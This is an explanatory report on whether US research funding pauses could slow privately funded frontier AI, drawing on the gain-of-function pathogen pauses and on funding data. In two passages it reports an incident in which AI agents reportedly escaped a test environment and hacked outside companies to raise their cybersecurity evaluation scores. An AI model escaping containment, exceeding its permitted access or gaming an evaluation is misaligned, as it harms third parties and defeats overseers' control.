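# Can government funding pauses restrain AI research when most frontier development is private?

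## What is a funding pause, and why consider one for AI?

A funding pause is a temporary government decision to stop paying for a defined kind of research. The research stays legal and may continue with money from elsewhere. In the best-known example, the United States government stopped releasing new money in October 2014 for some gain-of-function research, which here means experiments that could make a pathogen more transmissible, more harmful or harder to treat. It lifted that pause in December 2017 and began a second, broader one in 2025. The idea occasionally comes up in debates about artificial intelligence (AI), where the worry is about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building them. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build those models mostly with private money, so it is far from clear that a government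 could slow them by withholding funding.

A funding ban is like a funding pause but has no end date. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans funding for the most dangerous gain-of-function work. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, banned funding in January 2026 for research on human fetal tissue from elective abortions, according to Harvard Medical School's list of rule changes.

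A funding condition is a rule that recipients of public money must follow to receive or keep it. For example, NIH (2026) calls its safety guidelines for genetic engineering a "term and condition of award", so an institution that takes NIH money must register a biosafety committee and report significant accidents within thirty days. In a voluntary moratorium, researchers themselves agree to stop, whoever funds them. Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* recounts how flu scientists did so for about a year from 2012, after two groups made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets. A legal prohibition forbids everyone from doing the work.

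Writers use "pause," "moratorium" and "ban" interchangeably. The Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* called the 2014 measure a moratorium, and The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) called it a funding ban, but it was neither as this report uses those terms.

### Grants, contracts and appropriations

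Congress funds federal research through appropriations, laws that set how much each agency can spend and for what purpose. Agencies pass much of this money on as grants or contracts. A grant supports a project that researchers propose and run, while a contract buys specified work and gives the agency more power to order a stop. Agencies commonly release multi-year grants one year at a time. According to Harvard Medical School's summary of the terms in all new NIH awards since October 2025, each further payment depends on available appropriations, satisfactory performance and compliance. NIH may also end an award that no longer serves its priorities, as far as the law allows.

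Agencies supervise the use of grants less closely than these terms might suggest. *One Bad NOFO?* (2025), a study of AI in federal grantmaking (a NOFO is a notice of funding opportunity), describes housing officials who used a grant to buy facial recognition cameras. Members of Congress demanded that the funding agency step in, but it did nothing because the officials had broken no rule of the grant. Agencies look mainly for fraud, while a pause would require them to examine the content of the research.

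### The steps of a pause

The executive branch can order a pause without a new law, because Congress mostly leaves agencies to choose which projects to fund. NIH's parent department, Health and Human Services, announced the 2014 pause jointly with the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). The 2025 pause began with an executive order from President Trump, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), which directed OSTP to write guidance for the funding agencies. The agencies then suspended the funding.

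Somebody then has to define what the pause covers, which is difficult. The U.S. government (2014) applied its pause to projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or better at spreading among them through the respiratory route. This wording covers an experiment with a harmless purpose if experts would expect it to produce a more dangerous virus, so it is stricter than the test of researchers' intent that the Congressional Research Service described. The pause excluded computer modelling, work on isolated genes, and tests on naturally occurring strains unless those tests were likely to produce such a virus. The 2025 order covers any infectious agent or toxin, not just the three viruses. It lists seven outcomes, including resistance to treatment and the revival of an extinct pathogen, and applies only if the research "could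 result in significant societal consequences".

Agencies must also identify which projects a pause covers, and NIH has relied heavily on researchers to report on their own work. In 2014 it found 18 projects that might qualify and asked the lead researchers to judge whether the pause applied. The U.S. government (2014) added that the funding agency would settle unclear cases one by one. Under NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014), new applications went through ordinary review. Reviewers noted any experiments that might be covered without changing the score, and staff then decided what to do, which could mean steering the applicant toward other experiments. In 2025 NIH shifted more of the search to funding recipients. Its *Implementation Update* (2025) of 18 June gave every awardee twelve days to review its own projects and report covered work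 that the agency had missed.

A funding pause can treat new and existing projects differently. In 2014 NIH kept accepting applications but released no new or continuation funding for covered work. Existing contracts stopped, but the government only asked existing grantees to pause voluntarily, so they could in principle keep spending the money they had until the next instalment failed to arrive. The second pause was stricter. Under its *Implementation Update* (2025), NIH stopped considering new applications for covered work from 7 May 2025. In June it terminated support for such work by foreign entities in "countries of concern" or in places with inadequate oversight, and it suspended all other covered work, including collaborations that received no NIH money.

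Waivers also became more limited. In 2014, a researcher who thought an experiment was too important to stop could ask the agency's staff for a waiver. If they found the case plausible, the head of the agency decided, and could grant the waiver only by stating in writing that the work was urgently necessary for public health or national security. The 2025 order implicitly allowed exceptions by requiring agency heads to report any to OSTP, but NIH announced that it would not accept requests for them.

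Neither pause had a fixed end date. Each was to last until the government adopted a new policy, which came late both times. The first pause was planned for less than a year but lasted more than three, and NIH then replaced it with an extra review step for risky proposals. In 2025 the White House allowed 120 days for a new policy, but the government took more than fourteen months to issue it. Even then, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the flagged projects on hold until agencies had issued guidance and set up a joint review body. Harvard Medical School still listed them as paused in November 2026. When the suspension lifts, projects that meet the full definition of dangerous work will be banned, and borderline ones will go to the review body.

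### The AI work that people want to restrain

Building a frontier model takes compute, algorithms and skilled people. Compute is the computing power used to train, test or run AI models, and at the frontier it means many thousands of specialised chips. Algorithms are the methods developers use to turn that computing power into a capable model. These methods improve over time, and improvements that reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability are called algorithmic progress. Few people can devise such methods and run such training, so some governance researchers treat them as a separate point of control.

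People who call for restraint in AI research usually mean capabilities research, which aims to make systems able to do more. They worry most that AI systems will take over this research from humans. Most of them want more safety research, which aims to make systems reliable, controllable and less likely to cause harm.

"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of 28 July 2026, addresses that prospect. It had 1,134 signers at launch, all employees of leading AI companies, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*; by the end of August it had 1,370. The signers wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. AI systems could then help build better ones, which would speed up progress further, and the signers saw "a real risk" that capabilities would outrun anyone's ability to understand or control them. They argued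 that no company or country could easily respond alone, because whoever slowed down first would be at a competitive disadvantage.

They asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. A disclosure by OpenAI a week earlier helped their case. As Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI said its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score better on a cybersecurity evaluation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training.

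The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reprinted a tally that put the letter's signers at 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. But they included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, and both companies endorsed the text. Fortune (2026) called the wording "notably careful and slightly vague". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers advanced AI a probable cause of human extinction, thought the letter far too soft, and remarked that a bridge would close at once if experts disagreed this badly about its safety. Mowshowitz defended the vagueness as necessary to get so many people to sign.

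The letter left open what the tools should be. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, offered four a week later:

- a mandatory temporary pause on improving frontier models;
- minimum shares of each company's compute for serving outside users and for safety work done in the open;
- a limit on how capable a model companies may use to automate their own AI research;
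- a ceiling on risk, with independent assessors to enforce it.

Every one of these is an order to companies. Research funding does not figure among them.

### Where funding enters the debate

*AI Policy Levers*, a 2021 review by the AI governance research centre GovAI, covers ten tools that the US government could use to shape AI for national security reasons, starting with those it is most likely to use. Federal spending on research and development comes first, ahead of foreign investment restrictions and export controls, while antitrust enforcement is near the bottom. A high rank doesn't mean that a tool can restrain AI research, and a government can shape a field by spending more as well as by spending less. The US government readily uses its research budget because doing so requires little new authority, but that doesn't show whether a change in the budget would affect private developers.

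MIRI's own researchers, Barnett and Scher (2025), come closer to the question in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They want governments to build the capacity to halt frontier AI, chiefly by controlling chips. Algorithmic progress threatens that plan because better methods let a developer do more with fewer chips and so stay under a limit on compute. Among some 400 research questions, they therefore ask how to discourage work on algorithmic progress or on distributed training, which spreads a training run over many sites. They don't answer the question, but they suggest rules, funding and changed social norms as possible means. They don't elaborate on "funding", which could equally mean withholding money or paying researchers to do something else. They later mention a programme that gave former Soviet scientists incentives not to work on nuclear technology.

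Joe Borelli, a former minority leader of the New York City Council, explicitly compares AI with pathogen research in the Washington Examiner's *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026). He sees ambitious people in both fields pushing a technology without clear restraint, and he counts the escaped OpenAI agents as AI's version of a lab leak. He approves of the ban on gain-of-function funding. (He dates the executive order behind it to July 2026, but the order is from May 2025 and the policy implementing it came in July.) For AI, though, he rejects "that same extreme approach" because he thinks it would stop American companies from building AI. He asks instead for mandatory incident reporting, closer oversight of models that companies use only internally, and some way to pace development together with China. But withholding federal research money would not stop a company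 that doesn't depend on it, so if anything, the parallel fails because the measure would be too weak.

The federal government could have extended the pathogen approach to some AI work in July 2026 but did not. Its new policy allows federal funding for purely computational biology, including the design of novel biological agents on a computer, unless a foreign "entity of concern" takes part. The administration chose instead to have an interagency group monitor the overlap of AI and biology, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

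A funding pause binds only those who take the money. In 2014 the government could only "encourage" researchers with other funding to stop as well. The 2025 order called for a separate strategy on research without federal funding, and for a legislative proposal wherever existing powers fell short. The 2026 policy states in a footnote that stopping such work at every US institution would require further action by Congress. These limits applied even in a field where public money pays for a large part of the research. In frontier AI, the companies that train the leading models pay for the work themselves. A pause would first affect university groups and others who depend on federal grants, while the training runs that worry the signers of "Pacing the Frontier" could continue.

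## How much frontier AI research does public money pay for?

Public money pays for very little frontier AI research directly, although the field grew out of government-funded work. Companies built 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025 (91.6%), according to the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Companies and universities jointly built five more, a university built one alone, and two came from elsewhere. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11.

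"Notable" is a looser standard than "frontier". The count comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that hand-picks models that advanced the state of the art, had historical significance or attracted many citations. Industry also trains the models that use the most compute, so its share of frontier models is probably even higher. But the count only shows who built each model. A frontier developer, meaning a company or other body that trains frontier models, could in principle do so on a government grant, and ruling that out requires funding data.

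### Federal spending on AI

Stanford HAI counts $20.4 billion in US government AI grants and contracts from 2013 to 2024. Grants make up $15.9 billion and contracts $3.9 billion. The rest went through "other transaction agreements", which free an agency from many of the usual purchasing rules. The total has grown fast, with agencies committing $5.9 billion in 2024 alone, more than a quarter of the twelve-year sum.

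The median grant is small, at about $304,000, enough to support one or two doctoral students for a few years. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services gave 42% of the grant money, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research in most sciences, gave 38%. Much of the health money presumably pays for applying AI to medicine, not for making general-purpose models more capable. The Defense Department gave only 2% of the grant money. It accounted for 74% of contracts and other agreements, but these came to just $0.8 billion that year, and some of them buy finished products.

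A narrower count covers only what agencies classify as AI research and development. The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), an annual White House report to Congress, puts the president's request for the 2026 fiscal year (October 2025 to September 2026) at $2.8 billion. About $1.8 billion of that is for programmes devoted to AI, and the rest is for the AI parts of other programmes, such as robotics and data analysis. The same two items total $3.9 billion in fiscal 2024 and an estimated $4.2 billion in fiscal 2025, so the request was a cut of about a third from 2025. NIH would get the largest share, roughly $750 million, ahead of the Defense Department ($640 million) and NSF ($520 million).

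Congress did not make cuts that large. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026), Congress gave all five main research agencies more than the president requested, and gave NSF more than twice his request. NSF's budget fell 3% from its 2025 level, and NIH's research funding rose 1%. If agencies kept AI's share of their budgets steady, federal spending on AI research in 2026 is closer to $4 billion than to $2.8 billion.

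The National Science and Technology Council says this research "intentionally complements industry investments". Its priorities include basic methods, shared datasets, technical standards, and AI systems that are easier for people to interpret and control, but not training frontier models.

### What companies and investors spend

According to Stanford HAI, investors put $285.9 billion into private US AI companies in 2025, 2.6 times as much as in 2024. More than half went to generative AI. The total covers private financing such as venture capital, so it leaves out what Google, Meta and other large companies spend from their own profits.

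In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) collected four technology companies' forecasts of their 2026 capital spending, which covers buildings and equipment. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. The total is $720–740 billion, of which they had spent over $515 billion by the end of September. Not all of this is for AI (Amazon also builds warehouses), and much of the AI equipment will serve customers instead of training new models. Still, private companies, not government programmes, are paying for the machines that frontier research runs on.

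Frontier developers also increasingly fund their own work. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company earned that amount in the first half of 2026 and that its operating cash flow was $3.9 billion, positive for the first time. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and operating expenses of $17.5 billion. The company has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, most of it on compute and infrastructure. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $25 billion a year in early 2026, according to Stanford HAI.

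Research spending is harder to isolate because the companies use similar chips to train models and to serve users. The best available figures are Epoch AI's, which Stanford HAI reproduces. OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on compute in 2025, about half of it on research and development. Anthropic spent $6.8 billion, including about $4.1 billion on research. Together, the two companies spent about $12.4 billion on research compute, excluding researchers' salaries. That is roughly three times the federal AI research budget for fiscal 2025.

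### How large is the gap?

The $20.4 billion of public money averages $1.7 billion a year over twelve years, or about 0.6% of private investment in 2025. This rough comparison exaggerates the gap, which narrows considerably with better-matched figures.

| What is compared | Public money | Private money | Public as a share of private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average year of public spending, 2013–24, against private investment in 2025 | $1.7 billion | $285.9 billion | 0.6% |
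| Both over 2013–24 | $20.4 billion | $471 billion | 4.3% |
| Both in 2024 | $5.9 billion | $110 billion | 5.3% |
| Both in 2024, with a high guess for secret work | $16.4 billion | $110 billion | 15% |
| Federal AI research in fiscal 2025, against OpenAI's and Anthropic's research compute in 2025 | $4.2 billion | $12.4 billion | 34% |

The biggest problem with the 0.6% figure is that it compares public funding and private investment from different years. The public figure is an average going back to 2013, when the government committed only about $80 million to AI, while the private figure is from the largest year of investment on record. Using the same years for both raises the public share to around 5%.

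Secret work is also missing. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, for example, takes part in the federal programme but has no line in the programme's budget tables. Nobody outside government can fill this gap. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federal R&D Funding, by Budget Function* (2026) puts all federal research and development, including facilities, at $199.3 billion in fiscal 2024, of which $105.7 billion was for national defence. If a tenth of the defence money, a deliberately high guess, went to AI work that appears in no public count, total public spending would be about 15% of private investment in 2024.

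Finally, investment is not the same as research spending, because investors also back companies that only apply AI, and a company can raise money long before it spends any. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion on hand. Comparing public and private research spending gives a public share of 34%, the highest in the table. But that comparison heavily favors the public side, because it counts only two companies' compute and none of their staff costs, while the federal total includes everything that agencies call AI research, even $102 million of work at the Department of Agriculture.

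The investment figures omit what Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon spend on AI from their own revenue, and including it would widen the gap again. Adding the four companies' capital spending to private investment would count some money twice, because developers raise funds from investors and then pay cloud companies, which use the income to build data centres. The four companies' capital spending for 2026 is more than three and a half times the entire federal research budget for fiscal 2024, which covers every field of research.

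The public share could be anywhere from under 1% to about a third, depending on what one counts. I would not put much weight on any single row. For a funding pause, the ratio matters less than who receives the money, because public and private money fund different people and different work even where the two sums are closest.

The companies receive public support in other forms too, such as tax relief for research or leases of federal land for data centres, but a pause on research funding would not affect these. A US pause would also not affect the "private" money that comes from foreign governments. For example, MGX, an investment company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, is a partner in Stargate, the data centre venture that OpenAI and others announced in January 2025.

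### What the companies owe to public research

But the companies build on decades of research that governments paid for. In the late 1950s the US Navy funded Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early system that learned to classify images by adjusting the strength of connections between artificial neurons. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which traces a network's errors back through its connections to work out how to adjust each one. They thanked the Navy's research office and a private foundation for support. Developers still train neural networks with backpropagation. Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton began their work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error, with money from the US Air Force. Frontier developers now use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason and to carry out long tasks.

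Some of the most important public support came from Canada, whose agencies funded Hinton's group in Toronto and Yoshua Bengio's in Montreal when neural networks were out of fashion. In 2014 Bengio, Dzmitry Bahdanau and Kyunghyun Cho published an attention mechanism, which lets a model weigh the parts of a text by their relevance to the word it is producing. Three years later, researchers at Google built the transformer, the basis of today's language models, around this idea. Google would have had a much harder time inventing it without the earlier publicly funded work.

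Universities also kept building their own models. According to Stanford HAI, Stanford and Tsinghua University in Beijing have each contributed to 26 notable models since 2014 and Carnegie Mellon to 25, compared with 191 for Google.

Two studies estimate how much industry in general depends on public research. For *Academic Research and Industrial Innovation*, Mansfield (1991) asked 76 large American companies about the products they had introduced between 1975 and 1985. The companies judged that, without recent academic research, about 11% of these products would have been substantially delayed or never developed. On average, about seven years passed between the research and the product. In *Government-Funded Research Increasingly Fuels Innovation*, Fleming, Greene and colleagues (2019) traced the links between US patents and government research, and found that almost a third of recent patents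 relied on federally funded work.

Neither study is about AI, and they measure dependence differently. A patent can cite a federally funded paper that its inventor could have done without, so the one-third figure may overstate how much industry needed the research. Mansfield's method may understate dependence, because managers may not know which older research their products depend on. Public research probably matters a good deal to private invention, but with a long delay.

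That delay is the main difficulty in slowing frontier AI by cutting public funding. A funding pause can't withdraw methods that are already published. It could only prevent future discoveries, and companies now make many of the relevant ones themselves. They also share less of what they find. According to Stanford HAI, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell how much current frontier methods still owe to university research, and it could be more than the companies acknowledge.

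Public money supports frontier research more immediately by training people. Grants pay the stipends of many doctoral students, who then take their skills to industry. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004. The United States may also be growing more dependent on the people it trains itself. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone.

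But this effect would be slow too. An American doctorate usually takes five years or more, so if a pause stopped universities from admitting new students in 2027, it wouldn't reduce the supply of graduates until the early 2030s. Cutting off existing students might even send some of them to the companies sooner. "Pacing the Frontier" says the companies may be close to automating AI research. If they are, a shortage of new PhDs in the 2030s would come too late to restrain much.

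### Europe and China

European governments signed AI contracts worth about $3.7 billion between 2013 and 2024, according to Stanford HAI. The United Kingdom accounts for $1.6 billion, Germany for $505 million and France for $320 million. The US total is $20.4 billion, but more than three quarters of that is grants, which the European figure leaves out. Without grants, the US total is about $4.6 billion. Even this comparison is rough, because European records often give a contract's maximum value rather than what the government spent.

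Private AI investment in Europe was $20.9 billion in 2025, about a fourteenth of the US level. European governments may therefore pay for a larger share of their countries' AI research than the US government does. But they have much less frontier development to restrain. Epoch AI's list has only two notable European models for 2025, against 50 American and 30 Chinese ones.

Private AI investment in the United States was 23 times China's $12.4 billion in 2025, but the Chinese state also invests through government guidance funds, which are meant both to earn a return and to advance its strategic priorities. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put $912 billion into companies of all kinds between 2000 and 2023, including $184 billion into AI firms. That is more than the $131.8 billion of private investment in Chinese AI that it records for 2013 to 2025. In March 2025 China announced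 another state venture fund of $138 billion for AI and other advanced technologies.

The figures cover different periods, and a Chinese guidance fund invests in companies, while a US agency typically gives a grant to a university. A US funding pause would therefore mostly affect academics, whereas the Chinese government could withhold money from AI companies themselves. It is uncertain how much this would slow frontier development in China. Alibaba, which released more notable models in 2025 than any other Chinese developer, has a large business of its own to pay for them. The $184 billion estimate also stops in 2023 and covers AI firms in general, so it doesn't show how much went to the companies that now train China's leading models.

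## What did funding pauses do to dangerous pathogen research?

The US government funds most research that makes pathogens more dangerous, whereas most frontier AI development is privately funded. Its two pauses on pathogen research were therefore a favourable test of whether withholding money can restrain research. They stopped some experiments, delayed others and mistakenly covered a fair amount of low-risk work. It is much harder to tell whether they made a pandemic less likely.

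### The researchers' own moratorium

In late 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government on research open to misuse, read drafts of two papers on H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread between people. Two research groups had altered it to spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as a model for humans. The board could not forbid publication, but it first recommended that the journals leave out some details. In March 2012 it dropped that recommendation, unanimously for one revised paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*).

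In January 2012, while the argument went on, 39 flu researchers, including the leaders of both groups, agreed to stop any experiment that would make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. The moratorium was meant to last 60 days, but they kept extending it until it had lasted a year. Because the researchers imposed it on themselves, it applied regardless of who funded them, but they also decided when to end it.

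In February 2013, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued rules for funding H5N1 work of this kind. A proposal had to meet seven criteria and pass a review at a level above the funding agency. Epstein considers the first criterion, that the virus could evolve naturally, the most important. Creating a virus that would otherwise never exist adds risk while protecting almost nobody.

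### The first funding pause

Accidents at government laboratories led to the 2014 pause. That summer the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have exposed dozens of its employees to anthrax, and it admitted shipping a dangerous flu virus by mistake. Forgotten vials of smallpox virus turned up in a storage room at NIH. None of these incidents involved a pathogen that scientists had deliberately made more dangerous, so a pause on gain-of-function research would not have prevented them. But the accidents made it harder to trust that laboratories could contain such a pathogen.

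Scientists split into two camps, and hundreds signed each camp's statement. The Cambridge Working Group, which the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch helped organise, wanted researchers to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until someone had properly assessed the risks and benefits. Scientists for Science replied that laboratories could do the work safely and that its results were too unpredictable to weigh the benefits in advance.

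In October the government roughly took the first group's side. It said it chose influenza, SARS and MERS viruses for the pause because they spread easily through the respiratory route and could cause pandemics. Although only HHS had funded the disputed flu experiments, the pause bound every federal agency, so researchers could not take a blocked project to another agency.

The pause covered few projects. NIH first notified 18. Its director, Francis Collins, later put the number affected at 21 and said that ten of them, nearly half, had received exceptions over the years, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*. Five of the ten concerned flu and five MERS, TheBlaze (2017) reported. Exceptions were for "urgently necessary" work, and Epstein stresses "urgently," since research that was necessary but could wait did not qualify.

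Some lines of research continued through safer experiments while riskier ones were postponed. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison had led one of the two ferret studies. During the pause, his team used a system without live virus to look for mutations that help bird flu viruses copy their genes in mammalian cells. When the pause ended, he planned to propose testing how those mutations affect the replication of the virus itself, according to *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, a report from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre.

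The government used the time to commission a risk-benefit study of about 1,000 pages and to sponsor two public symposia. The biosecurity board made its recommendations in May 2016, but HHS took another nineteen months to adopt a policy.

### Case-by-case review, 2017 to 2024

The new policy replaced the list of three viruses with a test of what an experiment would produce. Under NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017), a proposal needed department-level review if researchers could reasonably expect it to create, transfer or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen", meaning one likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in humans as a result of enhancement. Formally, the pause ended only for HHS. Other agencies remained bound by it until they set up a similar review, and according to Epstein, none did.

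Only four projects went through the review in seven years. Two of them had been on hold since the 2014 pause, and HHS approved both with changes. It funded the third without its most dangerous part and rejected the fourth. Epstein finds the total surprisingly low. In a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Either many of them misunderstood the definition or most of the relevant work escaped review, and he finds neither explanation very reassuring.

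Some projects may also have changed before they reached the department. A committee at NIH's infectious disease institute screens proposals first and lets researchers modify or remove the part that would need review, according to *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. If researchers often did so, the policy had more effect than the four reviews suggest.

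The review process could also take years, and for one team it had much the same effect as a pause. In February 2022 the team asked NIH for money to study mutations that the COVID-19 virus had acquired in nature, by adding them to a weakened version of the original virus. Expert reviewers thought the project worth funding, but HHS rejected it in July 2024. In Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work*, the lead scientist said this was partly because so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful.

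In May 2024 the Biden administration issued a policy that required special review for more studies, though not as many as officials had proposed a year earlier, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The 2017 rules had exempted surveillance and vaccine development, however dangerous the resulting virus, and the new policy removed that exemption. It also dropped the requirement that the pathogen be a credible source of a future pandemic, which Epstein considers a serious mistake. Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus, but he complained to Zimmer and Mueller (2024) of the *New York Times* that the public would learn too little about the research under review. President Trump signed an order calling for a replacement on 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect.

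### The second pause

NIH announced in July 2025 that it was suspending 40 projects. Britschgi (2025) reports in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* that the list disappointed even people who had campaigned for strict rules. It included work on bacteria and fungi that posed minimal risk to the public, but almost none on viruses. About half of the projects concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Some were antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen.

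Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a longtime critic of gain-of-function research, says NIH's virology staff "nullified" the order by not reporting their own projects. He thinks dozens of studies on SARS, MERS and bird flu viruses should have stopped. NIH has responded to other criticism by saying it strongly supports the order.

### The policy of July 2026

The current policy turns part of the second pause into a funding ban. The U.S. government defines the research it covers by seven outcomes:

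- making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms, built from mirror images of life's usual molecules;
- weakening immunity to the agent or the effect of a vaccine;
- making the agent resist treatment or escape detection;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
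- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

The outcomes are almost unchanged from a 2012 policy, which covered only 15 pathogens and toxins and required extra oversight rather than a ban. They now apply to any biological agent if the research could have "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions or heavy farming losses.

Agencies may not fund research that seeks or achieves one of these outcomes, or that has a "substantial risk" of doing so. They may fund research that "could potentially" lead to one, but only after review. Research falls into this second group only if experts see a more than trivial likelihood of the outcome. The policy does not define when a risk becomes substantial, although that decides whether a project needs a review or cannot receive federal money.

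A single government-wide body will review the borderline projects. Its members will be officials and experts from fields including microbiology, biosafety, ethics and law enforcement. It should normally make a recommendation within 90 days, or within 30 in a declared emergency or when national security is at stake. It may also audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that the rules do not apply to their work, which could address the under-reporting that Ebright alleges. But the agencies that pay for the research set up the body and still decide what to fund.

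A researcher or institution that violates the policy may lose current federal funding immediately and become ineligible for federal life science funding for up to five years. This can happen even if a dangerous result was unexpected and the researcher failed to recognise it and report it within 24 hours.

The policy also reaches some privately funded work. Each year, an institution that receives federal life science money must report any dangerous or potentially dangerous research it does with other money. The government "strongly" encourages these institutions to stop the dangerous part, but does not require it. It also urges institutions without federal funding to adopt equivalent oversight, and warns that failure to do so "may affect future eligibility for federal funding and contracting." A company that never wants a federal grant or contract can ignore this warning, but a university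 hoping for one probably can't.

Purely computational work is exempt until a team proposes to build a dangerous organism it designed on a computer. The government says that stopping all such research, whoever funds it, would still take a new statute, but Epstein suggests that an existing law might be enough. The select agent law lets the government regulate especially dangerous pathogens regardless of who pays for the research, and officials could perhaps add enhanced pathogens to the list. Courts might object that the definition of enhanced pathogens is too vague to tell researchers what is illegal.

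### What stopped, and did the risk fall?

The evidence that projects stopped is fairly good. The first pause held back the 11 projects that didn't receive exceptions, and the second suspended 40. The pauses also affected work outside their intended scope. Undark interviewed a virologist whose grant was on hold for months although he considered the flu strain low-risk, and another who had to stop all his laboratory's work on seasonal flu. A third, Seema Lakdawala, cut back her work with dangerous pathogens when she opened her own laboratory in 2015. These individual accounts don't show how common such cases were, but they suggest that the official counts understate how much research the pauses discouraged, and that a good part of that research was not very dangerous.

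There is no comparable evidence on risk. GAO examined 18 publications and reports, none of which identified an illness or outbreak that had definitively resulted from this kind of research. Of the eight experts it interviewed, seven knew of none either, while the eighth believed "beyond a reasonable doubt" that such research had caused the COVID-19 pandemic. Since there is no agreed case of such an accident before the pauses, nobody can show that there were fewer afterwards.

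The case that the pauses made people safer therefore rests on a calculation. In 2014 Lipsitch and a co-author used records of laboratory infections to argue that every study of this type carries a small chance of infecting a worker and setting off a chain of transmission. In simplified form, the expected number of outbreaks is

number of studies × chance of an infection per study × chance that an infection spreads widely.

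Several prominent virologists replied that the paper had misread the infection data and overstated the danger. But even if the true probabilities are much lower than the paper estimated, fewer studies still mean less risk. By this reasoning, stopping 11 of the 21 projects would have roughly halved their combined risk while the pause lasted.

That estimate assumes that the exempted projects were no more dangerous than the others, and that nobody did the stopped work with other money or in another country. It also counts only the risk from laboratories. If the research would have helped prevent a natural pandemic, stopping it made one more likely.

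### What the pauses cost

Virologists emphasize this last possibility. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology argued that the 2026 policy will "impede our ability as a nation" to deal with infectious diseases. The society's chief strategy officer would rather the government invest in safer facilities and better training.

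The evidence for this loss is mixed. Seven of GAO's eight experts agreed that the research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, though one of them considered the advances only incremental. The experts split four to four on whether it had helped produce vaccines or treatments. Defenders of the research can cite a 2015 experiment showing, years before COVID-19, that a SARS virus carrying the spike protein of a bat coronavirus could infect human airway cells. Critics answer that such studies did not lead directly to any approved vaccine or drug.

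Lipsitch also doubts that laboratory findings predict much about nature. Virologists once put a drug-resistance mutation into a common flu strain and found that it crippled the virus. As the strain evolved, the same mutation later became an advantage and spread around the world. Kawaoka says his work was useful because it showed that countries should stockpile bird flu vaccines. Both can be right, since a result can justify a general precaution without predicting which strain will cause the next pandemic.

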